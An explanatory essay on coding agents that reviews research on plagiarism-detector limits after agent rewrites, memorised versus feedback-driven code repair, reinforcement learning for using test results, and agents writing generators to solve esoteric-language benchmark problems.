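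Plagiarism detectors can, in some cases, show whether an agent copied text, which a comparison of files and functions can't do. People now also use JPlag, one of the best-known detectors, to defend programs that agents have rewritten. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) explains how JPlag works and tests what its scores can prove.

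JPlag first turns each program into a sequence of tokens. Unlike a language model's tokens, these represent the grammar of the code, such as an assignment, the start of a loop or a function call. This step discards names, comments and layout. JPlag then looks for runs of tokens that occur in both programs, ignoring runs shorter than a minimum length (12 tokens by default for Python). The score is the share of tokens that the matching runs cover.

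Suppose a function sets `total` to zero, loops through a list of orders, adds each price to `total` and returns the result. If someone renames `total` to `s` and `orders` to `items`, the sequence JPlag compares is still an assignment, a loop, an addition and a return. Replacing the loop with a call to Python's built-in `sum` produces a quite different sequence, even though the function does the same job. JPlag would ignore a match this short, but the same applies to longer passages.

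The score also depends on which program's length the match is divided by. If a program of 1,000 tokens appears in full inside one of 10,000 tokens, the match covers 100% of the first and 10% of the second. Moumoula and colleagues use the mean of the two figures, which would be 55% here.

### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

To find out how informative a low score is, the researchers had agents rewrite six popular Python projects, each under 15,000 lines, with the full source code in their workspace. The agents followed fixed instructions, then repaired their versions using five or six automatic checks of the program's behaviour. The person running the experiment never edited the code.

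In 54 of the rewrites, three agents each rewrote all six projects three times, with instructions to create a new design from the ground up. The other 15 rewrites were all of one project, a face-swapping program called Deep-Live-Cam, under different instructions. The median similarity for that project was 64% when the agents had to keep the file layout and 22% when they redesigned the program.

Of the 54 ground-up rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag similarity to their original, including six below 5%. Of these 42, 34 also passed all the checks. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their original. JPlag therefore couldn't distinguish these 22 from unrelated code, even though the agents could read the original throughout.

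The scores also varied widely between identical runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote algo, a tool for setting up private networks, three times with the same instructions, and the results scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. In 7 of the 18 combinations of agent and project, the three scores fell on both sides of 25%. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variance, and the choice of agent for 0.1%. Some of this variation arose because agents left old files in place in one project, but differences between repeated runs were still the largest source of variance when that project was excluded.

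Someone who wants a low score can therefore run an agent several times and publish the lowest result. In this study, every combination produced at least one rewrite below 25% within three attempts.

### Why the comparison needs a program for the same job

Moumoula and colleagues also looked for telltale details that might survive a rewrite, such as the outside libraries a program uses, unusual text strings and configuration values. The rewrites kept 48% of the details selected from their originals, while unrelated projects contained 13%, so the details look like a good way to prove where a program came from.

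For each project, however, one of the researchers had also written a program that did the same job without copying the original. These control programs shared 50% of a larger set of details with the originals, and the agents' rewrites shared 45%. Only 19 of the 54 rewrites shared more of these details with the original than the control did. Most of the details came from the task, since any face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same image libraries.

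The controls are the weakest part of the study. The person who wrote them had read all six originals, which may have made the controls more similar to the originals than independent programs would be. The same person also extended the controls after seeing the first results, and for Deep-Live-Cam this changed whether the rewrites or the control shared more details with the original. Each project had only one control. The study therefore doesn't rule out that such details can reveal copying, and on algo the rewrites shared many more of them than the control did.

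A low JPlag score can't prove that an agent worked without the original program, since most of these agents scored low even when they had access to it. It also can't prove that an agent didn't draw on its memory of the program, since an agent that remembers a program inexactly should, if anything, find it easier to write something different.

A high score is much better evidence of copying, but it still needs a control. Programs for the same job may have similar code because the job requires it, so unrelated programs would set the baseline too low. The baseline should come from several programs that people wrote independently for the same purpose. The study's controls can't provide this baseline for JPlag, because the researchers accepted a control only if it scored 0% against the original.

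### The chardet dispute

These limits matter in a dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. In March 2026 its maintainer released version 7.0.0, which a coding agent had helped to rewrite from scratch. The old version's licence required modified versions to keep the same terms, and the maintainer put the new one under a more permissive licence. The library's original author objected that people who had seen the old code could not escape its licence by rewriting it. The maintainer replied that the two versions were at most 1.29% similar, as measured by JPlag.

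Moumoula and colleagues conclude that a score of 1.29% fits both an independent program and a rewrite made with the original at hand. That seems right, though the lowest score among their rewrites was 1.8%. They also warn that their results may not carry over to chardet, because most of the projects they tested rely heavily on outside libraries, while chardet's value lies in its own algorithms. The score is evidence that the new version contains little of the old text, but it gives almost no indication of whether the agent or the maintainer used the old code.

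Companies that want to avoid such disputes sometimes use a clean-room process, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the source code writes the new program from it. Records of who had access to what serve as evidence that the second team worked independently. A company using a coding agent can keep the original out of the workspace and save the logs to prove it, but nobody can remove the original from the model's weights if the model trained on it.

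This evidence does not settle the legal question. In Computer Associates v. Altai (1992), an American court first set aside the elements that efficiency or outside constraints had dictated, and then compared the two programs. A control program written for the same job similarly helps show which similarities the task explains.

### The Z80 emulator and the C compiler

antirez's agents searched the Z80 emulator for copied code and reported only standard patterns and details that the processor requires. This was more than a token comparison, because the agents could also recognise similar logic in different code. But they decided which patterns were standard by judgement, without measuring how often other emulators share them. As with a low JPlag score, finding no copied text doesn't show that the model wrote the emulator without drawing on stored code. The search also covered only one run,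 and another might have produced code closer to an existing emulator.

A fairly easy improvement would be to use the dozens of Z80 emulators that programmers have written by hand as controls. Researchers could measure how similar each one is to its nearest human-written counterpart, then do the same for emulators from many agent runs. If the agents' emulators were no closer than the human ones usually are, recall of a particular emulator would be less likely. If they were much closer, the task alone could not easily explain the similarity. Human programmers also borrow from each other, so the comparison would work best with emulators whose history is known.

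Lattner reported that the C compiler has an architecture like LLVM's and uses some of the same names. C does not require those names, so they suggest a link to LLVM, though it may be only through LLVM's documentation. The comparison lacks a control, which should be a set of independently written compilers, preferably in Rust and by people who know that documentation but have not worked on LLVM's code.

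Some observers found the standard headers familiar. Shared mistakes, unusual comments or the same arbitrary order of declarations would be stronger evidence of copying than shared function names. Derek Jones searched for copied comments and found none, but that result has the same limits as a low JPlag score. Ordinary token matching would help little with the compiler as a whole, because Claude wrote it in Rust and most existing compilers are in C or C++.

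### Looking for recall while the agent works

Researchers can also look for recall in the trace, the record of an agent's commands, output and written reasoning. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., 2026) combines this with a comparison of the finished code and the original source. Agents rebuild scientific software without internet access, from either a paper's abstract or its full text. A language model then reads each trace and flags technical details of the original software that were not in the material the agent was given. The researchers also measure how much of the agent's code is in runs of at least 25 tokens that exactly match the original source.

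Reading the transcripts can reveal a remembered design even if the agent writes it in new code, as when GPT-5.2 mentioned Django's `edit_only` parameter, while exact matching can reveal recited text even if the agent never mentions remembering it. Unlike JPlag, exact matching misses copied code when the agent changes the names. It may also count standard code that many programs contain. The model that reads the transcripts can mistake a good guess for a memory, so its results need to be checked by hand or against transcripts from similar tasks where no original exists.

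To find signs of recall in the Z80 emulator transcript, a reader would have to look for facts that came from neither antirez's documents nor the test output. An undocumented flag rule would be weak evidence, because many articles describe it. The name of an internal function from one particular emulator would be much harder to explain without recall.

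## What feedback from running the code adds

Agents on ProgramBench could run the original program any number of times while they rebuilt it, so their scores reflect both what the models learned in training and what they found out by running the program. The same applies to antirez's Z80 emulator, which Claude could check against ZEXALL. To judge between the three views, we need to know how much of an agent's success comes from running code, and how running code helps.

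### Attempts, selection and information

Running a program and rewriting it can help in three ways. The simplest is that the agent gets more attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 20% chance per attempt becomes 67% over five.

Extra attempts help little unless something picks out the one that works. Tests can do this with just a pass or fail result, which the model doesn't need to see. For example, a script could run the tests on five programs and keep whichever passes.

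Test results can also inform the next attempt. For example, an error message that points to line 40 might raise the chance of success from 20% to 50%. The model learns something about its own program only when the results inform its next attempt in this way. But when an agent's fifth version passes, an observer can't easily tell whether the error messages guided it or it got lucky.

Experiments therefore need a control in which the model makes the same number of fresh attempts without seeing its earlier failures, and the same tests are used to select among the results. If feedback leads to more successes than this control, the difference comes from the information in the feedback. The formula can't replace the control, because it assumes that attempts are independent, and attempts within one session aren't. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in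 which assuming independence overestimated the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

### Testing a program in parts

Suppose a program has 20 parts and a model gets each one right half the time. If the model always writes the whole program and tests only the whole, it will get all 20 parts right about once in a million attempts (2^20). If it can test each part separately and keep the ones that pass, it needs two tries per part on average, or about 40 in total. Each try produces only one part, so the model writes about as much code as in two whole programs.

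For this to work, the model needs only a pass or fail result for each part, and doesn't have to interpret any error messages. The program is missing 20 bits of information. Testing one part supplies one bit, because a pass and a fail are equally likely. Testing the whole program supplies only about 0.00002 bits, because it will almost certainly fail.

A model whose weights lack hundreds of bits of the information needed to specify a finished program can still write that program by running small tests, as long as it proposes a correct version of each part reasonably often. If it never proposes a correct version of one part, more tests won't help.

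The calculation assumes that the program divides into independent parts, that every part has a perfect test, and that a failed try doesn't make the same mistake more likely next time. None of these assumptions fully holds for real software. If each test lets through one in ten faulty parts, about 9% of the accepted parts will be wrong, and all 20 will be right only 15% of the time. In the cache example, storing an entry and deleting one could each pass its own test, because the fault was in their order. When the Spectrum emulator couldn't load tapes, the agent had to change a main function that had worked well until then.

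The Z80 comes unusually close to the ideal case because ZEXALL tests each group of instructions separately, and most instructions don't depend on how the emulator carries out the others. Carlini similarly used GCC to turn one failing kernel into tests of smaller sets of files.

### Repair compared with a fresh start

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with writing new ones, keeping the total number of attempts equal. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each problem and repaired each one once, its success rate was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times its rate with 22 fresh attempts. Repair was therefore hardly better than starting again, and it needed a variety of programs to start from.

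The failures contained useful information that GPT-4 was poor at extracting. In a small follow-up, human programmers explained the bugs in place of GPT-4, and the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

Newer models do somewhat better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave four open models up to five attempts at 164 short Python problems. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% when it saw error messages and 90.9% when it started afresh each time. Llama 4 Scout also did better with error messages, Qwen3 32B did equally well either way, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better starting afresh (79.9% against 76.8%). These differences are small, since Llama 3.3 70B's 2.4-point gain is only four problems. The models also chose their most probable token when repairing but sampled at random when starting afresh, so the error messages were not the only difference.

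Arimbur reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than fresh attempts. That comparison is biased towards repair, because repair stopped at the first success, while all five fresh attempts ran even when the first one passed.

The kind of error mattered more. Across all seven models in the study, repair succeeded for about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error identifies the missing name, while a model given a wrong answer has to work out the cause. The gap is what one would expect if more informative feedback helps models repair code, although undefined names may also just be easier to fix.

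More detailed feedback doesn't always help models repair code. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired 57.9% of programs with test results, 49.2% with compiler messages, and 63.6% with mixed feedback. These percentages include repairs that the models might have made on a second try without feedback. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) confirmed that test results were the most useful single kind of feedback for Python. In Java, however, detailed test output was not significantly better than a simple message.

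### False errors and placebo facts

Researchers can also isolate the effect of this information by giving a model false feedback. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues at Meta did this in *RLEF* (2024) with Llama models they had trained to use test results. The models had several attempts at each programming-contest problem. In the control condition, the error messages came from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, but a session still ended as soon as a program passed the public tests. The control therefore removed only the information in the error messages, while keeping the extra attempts and the selection by tests.

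False messages made a single session less likely to succeed, and the drop was larger when a session allowed more attempts. But they only slightly reduced the chance that at least one of ten sessions would succeed. True messages helped the models find a solution more reliably, but with enough sessions the models mostly didn't need them.

İşcan used a placebo in *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026). The experiment covered 290 cases in which a small model had failed a Python problem eight times. The model then got four more attempts under each of several conditions.

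| What the model saw of its failed attempt | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and generic remarks | 11 |
| The failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

The facts from running the code helped, since generic remarks in the same format achieved much less. But the facts only made up for the harm of showing the model the failed program, and it would have done just as well starting over without either. In a small separate sample, the generic remarks did better than the facts, so I wouldn't put much weight on the facts' advantage.

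Gumaan's experiments suggest why a failed attempt can do harm. Six small models chose among four actions, one of which was bound to fail. They gave the failing action a probability of 6% before the attempt and 54% once the context contained the action and its error message. About 83% of the effect came from having the action's text in the context, which made the model likely to copy it. When the harness replaced the text with a description of what had gone wrong, 76% of the effect disappeared.

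The models in both studies had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and Gumaan found that the tendency to copy weakened as models got larger. We can infer little from these results about how well Claude or GPT uses an error message, but they show that a model can do worse after running code and reading the result.

### Agents that may not run the code

Full agents can inspect files, plan and revise, so running code is only one of their sources of information. To measure how much it contributes, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, gave agents 200 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a related set, SWE-bench Lite. In one condition, the agents could run anything. In another, the researchers told them not to run tests or project scripts, and left out the software the projects needed to run.

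Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved 65.5% of the tasks when it could run code and 63.5% when told not to. For Codex with GPT-5.2, the figures were 74% and 73.5%. Claude Code sometimes ran tests anyway, so the researchers repeated one set of 100 tasks with the test commands blocked. It solved 63, compared with 67 when it could run them.

The drop is much smaller than the step-by-step view predicts and roughly what the decompression view predicts. Models have also memorized parts of the fixes for many tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Lin and colleagues argue that the agents are not reciting fixes, because Claude Code submitted the same patch in both conditions for only 24% of tasks, and Codex for 1%. This rules out a model that always outputs one stored text, but a model that has memorized the substance of a fix could write it differently each time.

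The researchers also tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training data ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 10% of the tasks in both conditions. But the fixes had been public for some time before the benchmark came out, so the model could still have seen them.

A simpler explanation is that most of these tasks involve few uncertain decisions. The two commercial agents finished more than half of them with a single edit. Such a fix resembles one part of the 20-part program, and testing one part in stages gains little. The study doesn't show that running code helps more with complicated fixes. Of the 13 Verified tasks whose official fix changed at least four separate places, Claude Code solved six without running code and three with it, but 13 tasks are too few to conclude much.

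Lin and colleagues didn't test agents on whole programs, where the staged-testing calculation predicts a much larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ProgramBench when told to probe the original program first. This is some evidence that running code matters more when an agent has to discover what a program should do, though newer models didn't clearly benefit.

### Passing the wrong tests

Many of the failed bug fixes had passed tests that the agent ran itself. Among failed tasks where the agent tested its patch, the patch passed at least once in 81% of Claude Code's cases and in all of Codex's. As in the cache example, an agent's own tests can contain its misreading of the task. Such tests lead the agent to choose a wrong patch, and may even steer it away from a right one. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that wrong expectations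 in an agent's tests can redirect the repair.

An agent can also pass a good test without finding the bug. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) inserts known bugs into working programs and measures precision, meaning how much of a model's edit was necessary. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests for 76% of programs, but its precision was only 40% because it often rewrote correct code. On a harder set, GPT-5.5 passed 84% with a precision of 61%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76% with a precision of 78%.

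Models fixed more programs when they had three attempts and could see the tests and error messages, but their precision didn't improve. Even Claude Code reached only about 50% precision. These models may often respond to a failed test by writing the code again, with the tests then used to select a version that passes.

Word-for-word memory doesn't explain the rewriting, even though a model that had memorized a function would be expected to rewrite it. When the researchers reworded the original programs before inserting bugs, precision rose by about three points. The rewriting seems to be partly a habit, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points when the instructions no longer asked for minimal edits. A model that rewrites a function may therefore still be able to find the bug in it. The agent working on the ES-1841 emulator was clearly able to find a bug, since it traced a fault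 to a single processor instruction.

### Why repeated repair slows down

Most gains from repair come early. Arimbur found that the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total improvement. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes an exponential decline in debugging effectiveness, usually with a sharp drop after the third attempt. GPT-4, by then an old model, lost all its effectiveness by the third attempt.

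Some of this decline would happen even if the model used feedback equally well each time. Suppose half the problems in a set are easy, with an 80% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The model will solve 45% of the problems in the first round, 23% of the remaining problems in the second, and 13% of the problems still unsolved in the third. The success rate falls because the remaining problems are mostly hard. Failed attempts that pile up in the context may reduce it further.

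These curves describe repeated attempts at one short function, so they don't imply that an agent building an emulator should stop after three rounds. In a large program, each failed test may reveal a different fault, which the agent is trying to fix for the first time. On the hard ProgramBench programs, the model that worked longest also scored highest.

### How training teaches a model to use feedback

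Language models don't automatically use test results well. Gehring and colleagues found that Llama models often submitted the same program again after an error message showed what was wrong. The team changed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In each training session, the model wrote a program for a contest problem and the harness ran it on the public tests. If the program failed, the harness added the results to the context and the model tried again, up to a total of three attempts. The final program then scored 1 if it passed all the private tests and −1 if it didn't. The model never saw the private tests, which made it harder to succeed by copying expected answers from the error messages. Training used about 12,700 problems and included a penalty that kept the model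 from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The table compares three fresh attempts with up to three attempts in which the model saw its test results. The problems come from a separate test set.

| Model | Fresh attempts | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
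| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, the test results made almost no difference. After training, they raised the larger model's score by about ten points. The smaller model became slightly worse at fresh attempts but much better at repairing code, so it had evidently learned more than how to solve contest problems. The improvement in repair also carried over to two sets of simpler problems with differently formatted feedback.

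The models learned to interpret errors without being shown how. Training made whatever they had done in successful sessions more likely, including changing the code in response to test results. The procedure for debugging is therefore stored in the weights, as Python's syntax is. The step-by-step view and the decompression view are both partly right, because agents follow a procedure that they recall from training. But the procedure works on error messages that the model has not seen before, so it can lead to a program that was never in the weights.

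### Does this training add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the latter in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after this training, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

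Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 10% to 80% but lowers its chance of solving another from 2% to zero. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 6% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first. On one training set, Yue and colleagues found that the success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the success rate within 256 attempts declined.

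They also found that the original models assigned a fairly high probability to the trained models' answers, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems, even when allowed many attempts. Their coding tests used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which answered without running any code first. They suggest that training with repeated interaction might give a different result.

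*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) replies that improving simple skills can create new complex ones. If training raises the chance of getting each part of the 20-part program right from 50% to 90%, the chance of a complete program rises from one in a million to 12%. The original model would have about a one in 4,000 chance of succeeding within 256 attempts, while the trained model would almost certainly succeed. Under the test used by Yue and colleagues, this would count as a new ability, although training only made each part more reliable.

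The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would produce a correct answer given enough attempts, and the same is true of a working compiler. A test of ability therefore has to limit the model to a practical number of attempts. For a long program, even a very large practical number may be too few to show what the original model could write in pieces.

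Several experiments test whether models learn to combine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), researchers trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle from which they had removed every solution of a certain form. The model learned to use that form anyway. Before training, it could already write such expressions, but it hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts. Training taught it to tell when to use them.

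*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills in new ways only if they already had the component skills. If a model had instead memorised the combined task, training only made its existing answers more likely. *OMEGA* (2025), however, found that training raised the score on one mathematical skill by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but usually raised scores on problems that combined two skills by 6 points or less.

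*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains whether the model gets one attempt or 256. Its method includes guidance from a teacher, so this doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a stronger model's solutions can add abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), an overview, concludes that raising the probability of answers a model can already produce can't explain every gain, and that having skills is different from being able to combine them. This fits the recombination view fairly well, since a model could learn better ways to combine remembered techniques without learning new techniques.

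*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a coding agent, although its agent searches for text and doesn't write code. To find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first look up who the director is. However often it repeats that search, it still needs the second one, just as a coding agent can't inspect the output of a program it hasn't run. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that the original never did, and failed one that the original had solved.

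Zhai and colleagues see this as evidence of new abilities, but a net gain of four is small. On mathematics problems, where the agent had no search tool and no relevant training, it gained three and lost three, so chance could explain much of the net gain. They also attribute the improvement to strategies the original model already had, which the trained agent used more often and with better reasoning about what it found.

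## How agents perform where no stored solution exists

Most of the tasks discussed so far had published solutions before the model was trained, so memory could explain part of any success. Other tasks had no such solution, or were very unlikely to have one. They include ordinary problems in rarely used programming languages, problems newer than the model, source code that its owners never released, and conjectures that nobody had proved. An agent can still use techniques from its training on these tasks, but it is unlikely to have memorized the answer, and in some cases it can't have.

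### Brainfuck and Befunge-98

Esoteric languages are programming languages that people design as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character. A program works on a row of cells that hold numbers from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. This line adds the current cell to the one on its right:

`[->+<]`

The minus sign subtracts 1 from the current cell, `>` moves the pointer right, `+` adds 1 there, and `<` moves the pointer back. The brackets repeat these steps until the first cell reaches zero.

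Adding two numbers that a user types is much harder. Brainfuck reads "12" as two characters with the codes 49 and 50, so the program has to convert characters to digits, handle minus signs, carry when a sum is too big for a cell, and convert the result back to characters. The language has no named variables or functions, so the programmer must remember what every cell holds.

A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and execution can move across it in four directions. This one prints "Hello World!":

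`"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@`

The quoted text puts the characters on a stack, with the H on top. Execution then moves right until `_` sends it back over the comma, which prints a character, and `>` turns it right again. When the stack is empty, execution continues past `_` to `@` and stops.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that in May 2026 GitHub listed 684,596 projects under the topic Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 86 under Befunge-98. Models' training data therefore probably includes some Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, but very little compared with Python.

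### Models without tools

Sharma and Chopra published their first results in March 2026 and revised them in May. They wrote 80 short problems, ranging from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Each problem has six tests, and a program must pass all six. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one each.

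The models then had to solve the same problems in five esoteric languages: Brainfuck; Befunge-98; Whitespace, which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks; Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays; and Unlambda, which has functions but no variables. The prompt included documentation for the language, but the models could not run any code themselves. GPT-5.4 had the best result in any language, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. It solved at most 5 in Brainfuck. No model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter.

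GPT-5.4 needed feedback to do even this well. After each failed attempt, for up to five rounds, it received every test's input, the expected output, and its program's output or error message. Without feedback but with eight fresh attempts per problem, it solved 7 problems in Befunge-98 and 3 in Brainfuck, so feedback helped slightly more than extra attempts did.

Most of GPT-5.4's Brainfuck programs were valid code, and many ran without crashing but gave wrong answers. The model typically recognised the right kind of algorithm but made mistakes translating it, such as moving the pointer one cell too far. This is roughly what the recombination view predicts, since the algorithm is familiar and the model makes errors when it has to express it in an unfamiliar language.

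Some of the low scores may be due to flaws in the study. Whitespace is supposed to ignore visible characters, but the study's interpreter apparently rejected programs that contained them, and no model solved any Whitespace problems. The paper's sample Shakespeare program contains the line "You are 72", which the reference card in the later study lists as invalid.

In one condition, the prompt contained three solved examples. The paper's appendix lists them as problems from the benchmark itself, so a model could have got three right in each language by copying. GPT-5.4 solved only two problems in Brainfuck, so either the list is wrong or something went wrong in the evaluation.

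### Agents with a workspace

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems. The two set-ups differed in many ways.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | File editing, shell commands and a local interpreter |
| Chances to revise | Up to five revisions | Unlimited local runs and up to three submissions |
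| Feedback | Inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs for all six tests | Output from inputs the agent chose; submissions returned results without the test data |
| Work kept between problems | None | All files, in one session of 80 problems |
| Instructions | Reply with code only | Test thoroughly and use every submission before giving up |
| Length limit | 32,000 tokens per reply | 32,000 tokens per turn, with many turns |
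| Sampling | Mostly a low, fixed level of randomness | The harness's default |
| Limit on a running program | 10 seconds, and 200,000 steps in Befunge-98 | 10 million steps |
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |
| Models | GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 |

Agents got more detailed test feedback in the first study. In the second, they never saw the tests and had to invent their own inputs. The next table shows how many of the 80 problems they solved in each language, with their SWE-bench Verified scores for comparison.

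| Agent | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 70 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 64 | 80 | 56 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 11 | 71 | 17 | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 65 | 6 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 2 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

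Sharma and colleagues ran every combination three times, and the totals for the same combination never differed by more than two problems, so luck can't explain the large gaps between agents.

Both studies used GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. In the four languages they share, it solved 16 of 320 problems in the first study and 319 in the second. Its weights were presumably the same both times, so nearly all the improvement must come from the set-up. The comparison can't show which of the many differences in set-up mattered most. Kimi K2.5 also appears in both studies, but the second paper gives its identifier as `kimi-k2-thinking`, which seems to be an earlier model. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only safe comparison.

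The agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified are within seven points of one another. This may be partly because many models partly remember that benchmark's projects and fixes, an advantage they lose when working in a rare language. But the two benchmarks also test different skills, and a weak agent may simply find Brainfuck much harder than Python.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents wrote Python programs that generate Brainfuck and wrote little of it by hand. The instructions did not suggest this method, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

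Suppose a Brainfuck program keeps a running total in cell 3 and the next digit in cell 7. The Python code stores these positions as `total` and `digit`, and prints four `>` characters whenever the program has to move from `total` to `digit`. If the agent later needs another cell between them, it changes the stored positions and regenerates the program. In handwritten Brainfuck, it would have to find and correct every movement the change affects.

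Opus 4.6 began by writing its Brainfuck programs directly. Its first three were short, and one that repeats a line of input had five characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and a handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. Opus then wrote a Python library for generating Brainfuck and used it to produce a program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests.

In a transcript of a session with looser rules, Opus's failed attempt at this problem also came from a generator and passed two of the six tests. Opus concluded that its program could not handle negative numbers or results too large for a cell, so it rewrote the generator to store each number as a sign and a series of decimal digits. It could not have identified the cause from the number of tests passed, so it had to work it out from its own code and test runs.

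The library also let Opus reuse its earlier work. When a problem asked for the least common multiple of two numbers, Opus planned a solution from its existing routines for multiplication and the greatest common divisor. The formula that connects them is a standard one, but Opus had written the Brainfuck routines earlier in the same session. Another problem asked whether one string is a rotation of another. Opus remembered the usual method, which is to join two copies of the first string and search for the second inside them. Searching for text is hard in Brainfuck, so Opus decided to try every rotation instead.

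### Banning generators and supplying helper code

To test how much the method mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Opus write directly in the target languages. In Brainfuck, Opus's total fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98.

This is strong evidence that generators helped, but the drop may overstate how much. To enforce the ban, the researchers also removed the agents' access to the shell, which agents normally use to run tests and other scripts, so some of the drop may be due to poorer testing. Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 5 in the first study, so generators don't account for the whole difference between the two studies.

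The generator did not have to be in Python. Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems when it had to write its generators in JavaScript and 55 when it had to use Rust. GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. Any familiar general-purpose language seems to work, though Opus did somewhat worse with Rust.

The researchers then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. One group received written advice, based mainly on what Opus had done, about generating code, storing numbers as digits and testing thoroughly. Another also received a small library of working Python code, without any solved problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems the agents solved.

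| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The Brainfuck library could assign cells, do arithmetic on decimal digits and print numbers. With it, Sonnet solved as many problems as Opus had solved without it. Sonnet could evidently combine these parts but had trouble making them, even with a detailed description. Haiku could do almost nothing with the same parts. The recombination view needs to account for both making parts and combining them, since an agent may know about a technique but be unable to implement it, or have working parts but be unable to assemble them.

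The Befunge-98 library contained only a simulator for testing programs, yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems with it, up from 11. The size of this gain is surprising because agents could already run Befunge-98 programs through the benchmark's interpreter. Perhaps having the simulator as ordinary Python code made it easier to run many tests or follow a program's steps.

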